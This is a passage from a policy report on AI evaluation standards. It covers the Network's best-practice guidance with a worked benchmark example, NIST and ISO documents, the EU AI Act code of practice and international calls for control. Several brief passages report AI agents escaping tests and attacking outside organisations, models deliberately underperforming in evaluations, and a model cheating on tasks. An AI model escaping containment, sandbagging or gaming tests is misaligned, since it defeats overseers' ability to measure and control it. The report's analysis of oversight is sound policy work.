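Few evaluators would object to the eight principles. An evaluation should have a clear objective, and its report should let others repeat the work. Evaluators should decide whether to measure a model's best or typical performance, and choose the settings to match. They should check the quality of their results even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts. They should describe each evaluation separately, make the headline findings clear to non-specialists, estimate uncertainty, and consider how a model performs in other languages and cultures.

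The members had not agreed whether evaluators should use risk models, which describe how a measured ability could lead to real harm. Some participants pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk, for example when they compare models on a public benchmark. The members also left open what evaluators should prioritise, which information they should keep private, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model alone.

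NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) called this consensus "preliminary" and said that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network. Agreement on testing methods is therefore partly negotiated, even on technical details such as prompt format.

The UK, which coordinated the Network in 2026, led the work of turning the principles into detailed advice. The members met again in Seoul in July and completed their first guidance document there. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes papers by three members on three of the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about a test's purpose and methods while withholding dangerous datasets and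 details of successful jailbreaks. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to start with the decision they are informing, ask which results would change it, and run cheap tests first. UK AISI mentions no paper on risk models or report templates.

### Following the guidance on a test of 200 questions

The Network's *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations, in which a program or another AI model scores the answers. It is meant for outside evaluators who use existing tests. An example would be a testing firm that a health ministry hires to find out which of two models knows more about infectious diseases.

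The firm first records why it is testing, which is to help the ministry choose. It then defines the construct, the specific ability it wants to measure. The firm might choose the ability to answer graduate-level questions about how diseases spread and how doctors treat them, which is more precise than "knowledge of infectious diseases", and note that this excludes laboratory skills and advice to patients. It should score transmission and treatment separately, because otherwise a model that is strong on treatment and weak on transmission could get the same total as a model with the reverse strengths.

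Next, the firm surveys public benchmarks. The Network advises evaluators to read some of the questions and check whether the best models have already saturated the test, whether the answers could have leaked into training data, and whether anyone has published results that could reveal a faulty setup. Suppose the firm settles on a benchmark with 200 open-ended questions and divides them into three non-overlapping sets.

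| Set | Network's starting point | In this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 questions | 5 | Trying things by hand and reading the answers |
| Tuning | 70–80% | 145 | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% | 50 | Producing the final score, once |

The firm must not look at the evaluation set while it is still adjusting prompts. The Network calls failure to separate tuning from evaluation one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose the firm tries 20 prompts on the tuning set, each with a true success rate of 60%. If their results vary independently, the highest-scoring prompt will get about 68% by luck. The same prompt should average about 60% on the 50 unseen questions, so reporting the tuning score would overstate the model's success rate by about eight points.

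The split makes scores less precise. A score of 60% on 50 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 on all 200. If the first model gets 30 answers right and the second gets 35, the firm cannot confidently recommend the second. Even if the second model got the same 30 right plus five more, equally good models would show a gap that large by chance about 6% of the time. Running each question several times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it does not make up for having only 50 questions.

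The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. For this comparison, the firm would do better to tune on 45 questions and keep 150 for the final score, which would reduce the margin of error to about 8 points. An evaluator who wanted to find the highest score a model could reach might prefer more tuning questions.

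The firm then fixes and records its settings, including the temperature, the amount of reasoning the model may do, and whether its safeguards are on. The settings also include which company hosts the model, because hosts may compress the same model or limit how much text it can read. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary between runs, for example because of how the host groups requests. The firm must score both models' answers by the same rules. It may give them different prompts if it wants each model's best performance, since a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

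A third model could score the open-ended answers, but the Network wants evaluators to check such a judge against people on a representative sample. One technique it suggests, prediction-powered inference, uses that sample to correct the final score. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of a model's answers. The firm's experts score 100 of all the answers, chosen at random, and accept 60, while the judge accepted 72 of the same 100. The judge's acceptance rate on the sample was 12 points too high, so the corrected score is 58%. This corrects the average, but the judge can still be wrong about individual answers, and the correction has its own margin of error.

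Before the full run, the firm should try a few questions and compare the results with published scores, since a large gap may mean that the host is serving a degraded version of the model. It should keep complete logs of both the tested model and the judge, and label each run as debugging, tuning or final, so that others can later tell whether it published its only final run or the best of several. The Network's glossary also describes preregistration as best practice, which means that evaluators write and approve their plan, and even a draft of the report, before they begin work with the model.

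The final report should state the uncertainty. NIST's AI 800-3 describes a statistical model for measuring it, which NIST tested on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. In many cases, this method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### What the Network left out

The Network limited its first document to tests that new evaluators are likely to run first and often. It excluded agent evaluations, tests of safeguards, assessments by domain experts, propensity tests, uplift studies and open-world evaluations. It also did not cover building new tests or interpreting results.

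Those exclusions mean the Network's advice does not cover most of the evidence behind the decisions that matter for governance. UK AISI's warnings about Claude Mythos Preview came from agent tests. OpenAI relied largely on expert trials to classify GPT-6 Astra and on safeguards to justify its release. The laboratory trial in biology was an uplift study.

The Network says many of its practices also apply to agents, and keeping logs and separating tuning from evaluation certainly do. But agents raise further problems, such as how to build the scaffold and how to isolate the test environment. UK AISI names agents as a priority for the next round of guidance. Starting with question benchmarks was a sensible way to reach agreement among ten members, but as a result the guidance is most complete for the evaluations with the lowest stakes.

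The lack of guidance on interpreting results may prove the more serious gap. Two institutes could follow the document, both find that a model answers 70% of virology questions, and disagree about whether that calls for safeguards. They would need a risk model to settle the disagreement, and the members had not agreed in February whether evaluators should use one. A government cannot cite the document as the reason for restricting a model, only as evidence that a score was properly measured. That evidence would at least narrow the argument with the developer to what the score means.

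The document also has no section on languages, although the February consensus included them and two of the joint exercises had found large differences between automated judges and native speakers in some languages. Such a section would be a good addition for the Network's members outside the English-speaking world.

### NIST's draft and the conditions for independent evaluators

The Network refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, for much of the detail. CAISI released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and the Network's July document still cited the draft. If NIST changes the draft, some of the Network's references may point to advice that NIST has since dropped.

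NIST's draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, has a wider audience than the Network's document. It is for technical staff at developers, companies that use AI, and outside evaluators. It covers agent systems as well as language models, and has a section on analysing and reporting results. Like the Network, though, CAISI covered only automated benchmarks, and its advice is voluntary. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a group of civil rights organisations praised the draft's attention to validity and reproducibility but wanted NIST to strengthen and expand it.

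Both documents concern how to run a test. Even a well-run test can mislead the public if the developer restricts the evaluator's access or controls what gets published. AEF-1, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, addresses this problem. It was written by the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations. The first version is dated 4 December 2025, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The Forum calls AEF-1 a standard, but evaluators wrote it for their own profession, and no recognised standards body has adopted it.

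*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that every agreement between a developer and an evaluator should set terms for access, the handling of confidential material, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the evaluator. It also warns that a developer with too much control over the evaluator's notes and records can undermine the assessment. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report illustrate this danger.

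Outsiders can rarely check whether an evaluator worked under such conditions. When Adan and colleagues applied AEF-1 to evaluation projects, including the joint exercises, they could not see the contracts and had to judge access and independence from public information. Publishing the main terms of each contract would solve this problem with little effort. AEF-1 also fitted some projects poorly because it was designed for third-party tests of developers' systems. The EU's AI Office has begun work on its own independence and qualification requirements for external evaluators, as its *Call for participants* (2026) explains. Unlike AEF-1, these would be connected to legal duties.

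### Testing standards at ISO and the IEC

International technical standards for AI come mainly from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, and companies and researchers take part through them. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat. China is a member, though it is not in the Network. National committees follow the subcommittee's work, including one on trustworthy AI at DIN, the German standards body.

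In November 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, the first completed part of a series on testing AI. The document, for which a joint working group with the software engineering subcommittee, SC 7, was responsible, applies the existing software-testing standards ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 to AI systems. Testers start from a system's risks and choose suitable methods. A further part, on verification and validation, covers formal proofs, simulation and evaluation. It reached the approval stage in February 2026, according to ISO (2026), and the American institute's online shop still listed it as a final draft in August.

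"TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing or when members are not yet ready to agree on a full international standard. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) nevertheless predicts that the series will become a cornerstone for organisations that want trustworthy AI. SGS would profit from this because it sells testing and certification.

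| Document | Responsible body | Latest known status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Best Practice* | The Network | Completed July 2026 | Running existing automated tests |
| NIST AI 800-2 | CAISI | Draft of January 2026 | Automated benchmarks, including analysis and reporting |
| AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum | Version 1, December 2025 | Working conditions of outside evaluators |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | SC 42 with SC 7 | Published November 2025 | Applying software-testing standards to AI |
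| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | SC 42 | Final draft, August 2026 | Verifying and validating AI systems |

None of these documents sets a pass mark for a frontier model's dangerous capabilities, and NIST's next contribution to ISO is also deliberately general. NIST's outline for a testing standard proposes an overarching framework without prescriptive methods, because the methods are changing too fast. NIST plans to hand over the draft and then have no more influence than any other contributor to a national body. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, based partly on the Forum's own reports. The Forum's member companies have more experience of testing such models than most standards committees, but they also have an interest in seeing their existing practice become the norm, so the committee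 should ask for evidence that the practice works.

### Standards written by the companies

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

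*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for standards on testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but no enforcement powers. The authority is reportedly modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA is stronger than the planned authority because it works under the supervision of a federal agency, it can fine or expel its members, and firms that deal with the public generally have to join. The AI companies had first wanted federal oversight as well, but a draft executive order did not win enough support in the administration.

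李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the planners had also not decided whether the body would test models itself or leave testing to CAISI. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be among the first companies covered, although the body's own benchmarks might later include them. Some people feared that the arrangement would let three companies decide what counts as a frontier model and write rules for competitors who had no part in drafting them. ISO's procedure is slower, but it protects outsiders better because each national standards body has a vote.

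The White House accord of September creates a second forum, where the companies that signed it have agreed to meet regularly to establish industry standards and best practices. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that this could matter a great deal, because competitors who coordinate on safety risk breaking antitrust law and the accord may give them some legal protection. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no detailed technical standard for what an auditor must test. Auditors could therefore start before anyone has agreed what they should test, and each company could get a different kind of audit.

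### Whether it is too early to standardise

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, wants minimum standards for AI testing that resemble those for accounting, with certified independent auditors. He called for them in October, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Investors can compare two companies' profits because both calculate them by the same rules. Buyers of AI models have no such rules, and the first joint exercise showed that even expert institutes can get different scores for the same model on the same test. If standards are delayed, companies will go on using their own methods, which become harder to replace as auditors and regulators get used to them.

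Setting a standard early risks locking in a weak method. A committee that wrote a standard for hacking tests in autumn 2025 might reasonably have adopted the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt from that July's joint exercise. Evaluators who still followed it the next spring would have badly underestimated Claude Mythos Preview, which could use far more tokens, and the developer could have cited an official result.

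That example is a reason to avoid fixing a number in a standard, but a much weaker reason to avoid fixing a procedure. The committee could instead have required evaluators to follow the exercise's advice to check where extra tokens stop helping, and to report the score at each limit. That rule would have worked for both the models of 2025 and Mythos Preview. Most of the Network's advice is also about procedure. Governments could now turn much of it into a standard that doesn't depend on which model is newest, with requirements for separate tuning and evaluation sets, complete logs, human checks on automated judges and published margins of error.

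But procedural standards leave evaluators a lot of freedom. The Network advises evaluators to look for cheating but gives no rule for scoring it, so its advice would not have resolved METR's difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two evaluators who follow the same procedure on different tasks also get scores that are not directly comparable.

Fixed tests solve that problem while they remain useful. NIST has started a voluntary programme that runs models on test data their developers have not seen, which should slow leaks and training towards the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks. Secret questions still become too easy as models improve, and outsiders cannot check them for mistakes.

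Setting a pass mark means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is a matter for governments rather than experts in measurement. It also changes the incentives of developers, who work hard to elicit a model's abilities when a high score helps to sell it. If a high score on a dangerous capability would bring restrictions, they gain from lowering the score with a weak prompt or a short token limit. Fixed pass marks are therefore least reliable for the capabilities that governments most want to control, unless they come with strict rules on elicitation or someone other than the developer runs the test.

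If a government needs a fixed test, it can plan for its replacement. The body in charge could run the old and new tasks on the same set of models before switching, and publish how much the scores change. METR published such a comparison when it expanded its task set in January 2026. A regulator could then adjust its threshold on the day the new test takes effect.

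## The European Union's code of practice and evaluation as a legal duty

Most of the tests described so far were voluntary, or followed rules that companies had written for themselves. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes evaluation compulsory for the most advanced models. The Act places this duty on a model's "provider", the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, wherever that company is based.

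### Which models the duty covers

The Act reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). Lawmakers chose this initial threshold to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

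A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. By this rule, training a model with 120 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 1.44 × 10^25, operations, so the presumption applies.

Compute is a useful first filter because a provider can calculate it before there is a model to test. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act's recitals rely on this, since training takes so much planning that providers should know in advance whether they will cross the threshold. Compute also doesn't depend on how hard anyone tries to elicit a model's abilities.

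But training compute is only a rough guide to capability. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 with little extra computing, still rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and remains above the threshold, although much smaller models have since outperformed it. Training compute also does not reflect improvements made after training, such as the better scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score.

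Under the Act, a model's capabilities can therefore outweigh the compute used to train it. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of parameters and the quality of the training data. For models that power AI agents, the Commission considers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none. This is hard to show because tests cannot rule out an ability.

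Another weakness of capability as a legal test is that the standard rises as models improve. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model six months behind the leaders might fall outside the definition and still be able to break into a hospital's network. The compute threshold, by contrast, is fixed, so it covers a growing number of ordinary models. The Commission can amend the threshold, but the Act in force at the end of July 2026 still had the original figure.

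### The code of practice and its signatories

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers look for weaknesses and ways to misuse a model. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. However, no recognised standards body has adopted such protocols for dangerous capabilities.

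The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills much of this gap. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and others, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the duties in Article 55. Signing is voluntary, and a provider may comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

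CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code also complies with the Act. But under the code itself, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing should save a company paperwork and some disputes with the regulator, but it does not make the company immune from enforcement.

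OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the code's signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission by other means that they meet them.

### Identifying the risks

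The company with the 1.44 × 10^25 model first has to notify the Commission. If it has signed the code, it also needs a framework that sets out how it will assess and reduce risks. It must approve the framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before launch. The framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might write such a framework.

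The company then identifies the model's systemic risks. Every signatory must consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The provider must also look for other risks, such as those to critical infrastructure or democratic elections, and decide which count as systemic. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm could occur.

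The company builds a risk model from these scenarios. The code requires such models, although the Network's members had not agreed whether evaluators should use them. The code allows rough estimates, such as "Probability: unlikely, impact: high".

### Evaluating the model under Appendix 3

Appendix 3 of the code sets three requirements for the quality of evaluations.

| Requirement | Meaning | Ways to show it |
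|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the conditions of the test | Large enough samples, repeated runs, no test questions in the training data, reading the transcripts |
| External validity | The result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test | Describing how the test differs from real conditions, using varied test environments |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Repetition by outsiders, giving the AI Office data and code |

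Most of the problems described in earlier sections would count as failures of one of these three qualities. The different limits on answer length in the first joint exercise threatened reproducibility, and a test on a simulated network without defenders has weak external validity. The code doesn't specify how much of each quality is enough. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), published shortly before the code, collected practices for all three.

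The rules on elicitation are more demanding. The company must use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating the model and to reduce the chance that it deliberately does badly. At a minimum, the company's testers must be as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the attackers in its scenarios. They must also test the model with the kind of scaffold and tools that customers are likely to give it. Testing only with default settings would breach this rule. However, the company chooses which attackers appear in the scenarios, and if it leaves out hostile states, it can justify much weaker elicitation.

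The evaluation team needs suitable expertise, enough computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Suppose the company tests hacking with a simulated company network and gives the model 20 attempts. It completes the whole attack once.

### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

The company must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They need expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and good information security. They cannot depend on the company financially or let it control their conclusions. They should get access, time and information comparable to what the internal team has. In this example, an outside firm builds a better scaffold, and the model completes the attack in 6 of 20 attempts.

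A provider can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The simpler case is when it cannot find any, despite an early search such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but the code does not specify how much more cautious the provider must be.

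A provider also does not need an outside evaluation for a risk on which the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be any model that was on the market before the code appeared, if the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. It can also be a newer model that has been through the full process. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the provider must have no other reason to think it more dangerous.

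Saturated benchmarks would make this comparison unreliable. The code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude saturated ones, but the provider chooses the benchmarks and the regulator sees the choice afterwards.

After launch, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The exception for similarly safe models also applies to these requirements. These terms are considerably better for evaluators than those METR accepted at Anthropic, which let the company remove non-public information from the report.

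### Comparing the result with a risk tier

For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. This last requirement stops a company from setting its highest tier just below the capabilities of its newest model.

Suppose the company's framework places a model in the second hacking tier if it completes the simulated attack at least 20% of the time. In the company's own test, the model succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts, or 5%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so the test does not rule out a rate of 20% or more.

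The code requires a safety margin for such uncertainty, including the possibility of weak elicitation, but lets the provider choose its size. A company that looked only at the 5% success rate would place the model below the tier, while a more careful company would use the upper limit of 25% and treat the tier as reached. With 2 successes in 40 attempts, the success rate would be the same but the upper limit would fall to about 17%, so the careful company would also place the model below the tier.

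The outside firm's 30% result shows that the company had underestimated the model in this case. Without that test, the company could have followed the code in good faith and still put the model in the wrong tier.

### Deciding and reporting

A signatory may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Our company decides that a model in the second tier needs filters that block requests for cyberattacks. It adds them, tests how easily attackers can get around them, and repeats the assessment. If the remaining risk is too high, it must restrict the release or keep the model off the market. The code does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the company has to choose one and justify it.

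The company then sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It also contains the evaluation results, the elicitation methods, any available outside reports, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can reveal a badly designed task but are far too few to check a success rate. The AI Office can request more samples.

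The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, and the AI Office may allow up to 15 business days more if it receives an interim version. The code therefore gives the regulator no time to approve a model before launch. The company may redact information if national security laws require it. This exception could matter a great deal now that the White House has tried to keep new models from British testers.

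| Step | What the code fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Four risks that everyone must consider | Other systemic risks, the scenarios and the attackers in them |
| Evaluate | Validity, reproducibility and strong elicitation | The tasks, the number of runs and when elicitation is good enough |
| Use outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Whom to choose, and whether an exception applies |
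| Compare with tiers | Measurable tiers, one of them not yet reached | Where each tier begins and how large the safety margin is |
| Proceed or not | No release with unacceptable risk | What risk is acceptable |
| Report | Contents and deadlines | How to justify the decision |

### The Commission's power to run its own tests

The AI Office can check these judgements by testing the model itself. Article 92 allows this when a provider's information is not enough to assess compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

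*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets out the detailed rules, goes further than any access agreement described so far. The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and the same access that the provider's employees have. It can stop the provider from watching the tests by making it switch off logging. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings.

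Finding people to run the tests may be harder. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced evaluators, including Irregular and SecureBio, have tested models with their developers' cooperation. The regulation does not automatically exclude such experts. This is sensible, because a strict ban could leave the Commission with people who have never tested a frontier model.

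The UK depends on the goodwill of companies and the US government for comparable access. The EU's power is also limited, because the Commission will usually have no basis for demanding access to a model that an American company never offers in Europe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal or recall.

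The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The fine is serious for the largest developers, but losing the European market would probably cost them more.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information at the end of August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after launch. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A request is not an accusation, but a company can be fined for a misleading answer.

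In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken out of tests and attacked outside organisations. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

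The companies may argue that the Act did not apply, because the incidents happened during tests and the Act has exemptions for research. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. This broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

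The official's position is awkward because a duty that begins only when a model escapes comes too late to require providers to isolate it well. The Commission has a better argument in the text of the Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The code also covers the period before launch. A court would still have to reconcile the Act's wording with the research exemption.

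The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory must make an initial report of a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July, so if the code applied, its initial report was due by 25 July.

### Audits in the United States

American states have begun to use outside audits for similar purposes. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California provided for a registry of AI auditors in 2026. A registry can help companies find a qualified auditor but does not by itself require them to hire one. The value of a requirement like Illinois's depends on what the auditor has to examine.

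The White House accord of September 2026 applies sooner, but it is the easiest to ignore because no agency can fine a company for breaking it. Unlike the accord, the EU's code specifies what a good evaluation requires, and the Commission can use its legal powers if a provider does not meet those requirements.

### The objections of industry and civil society

Developers object that the rules are costly and vague, and that the science behind them is immature. Cost is the weakest objection for the largest companies, which already run most of these tests and hire outside evaluators. It is more serious for a small European developer that has just crossed the compute threshold. The code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports and seek help from the AI Office, but they still have to evaluate their models.

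A better objection is that the code is vague. Meta declined to sign it, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said go far beyond the Act. Words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" appear throughout the code, and a company that reads them differently from the regulator risks a fine. However, precise rules, such as a fixed token limit, would have become outdated. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has argued that the Act can keep pace, pointing to the scientific panel's recommendations and to guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to take. Published decisions would help companies more, because they would show what the AI Office accepts in practice.

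A deeper problem is that the Act requires standardised protocols, which hardly exist given the state of the science. The code therefore requires the best available methods and a margin for their errors. This is a fair requirement for a company deciding on safeguards but a weaker basis for a fine, since two competent evaluators can get very different results from the same model. The Commission will have a stronger case if it penalises providers for skipping a required step or hiding a result than if it penalises them for choosing the wrong benchmark.

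Civil society groups object that providers test themselves. Providers choose the tasks, the risk tiers and how much risk is acceptable, and usually the outside evaluators too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, argues that outside assessments can complement internal testing but cannot replace it, because a company's own staff know its systems best. That is a good reason to keep internal tests, but not to let the company decide which results are acceptable.

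To avoid relying on the companies' word, the Commission is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Until those environments are in use, regulators will mostly be reading the companies' own reports. The AI Office could start by repeating one important evaluation from each new report, chosen after the company has submitted it. Providers would then have a reason to do every evaluation carefully.

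## The 2026 calls for common thresholds and an international institution

The European Commission can demand tests only of models that reach the EU market, and no international body has similar powers. On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a statement at the United Nations that asks governments to consider creating such a body. Seven weeks later France won support from governments and AI companies for a second statement, which focuses on what companies should do now.

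### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, had 22 first signatories. They were leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. (Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing. Companies in the first two make the most capable models. If von der Leyen's signature counts for the EU, the signatories represented five of the ten members of the Network of national testing institutes.

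The leaders gave recent incidents as their reason for acting, noting that AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems. They made three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
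- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The "mandatory" requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the leaders ask companies to write it into their own protocols and do not ask anyone to pass a law. The third demand is also cautious, since states need only "explore" an institution. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, repeated that wording when he welcomed the initiative, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

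Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The comparison overstates the proposed institution's role, because the IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites, whereas the proposed institution would only have to call a meeting when a model crosses a threshold.

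The statement does not define any thresholds, although governments had promised more than two years earlier to work on them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, they agreed to identify the capabilities that would pose severe risks without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A draft of the Paris summit's statement from a few days before the event, published in Transformer's *Leaked*, did not mention thresholds.

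### The Paris call for AI safety and security

French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants on 9 November 2026, some by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes in detail what they agreed, drawing on a communiqué from his office.

Governments, developers and researchers committed to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks that builds on the Network's work. The evaluations will focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. The signatories also agreed to strengthen early warning and incident reporting, and to study a specific mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to create confidential channels for whistleblowers and have promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that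 crosses borders.

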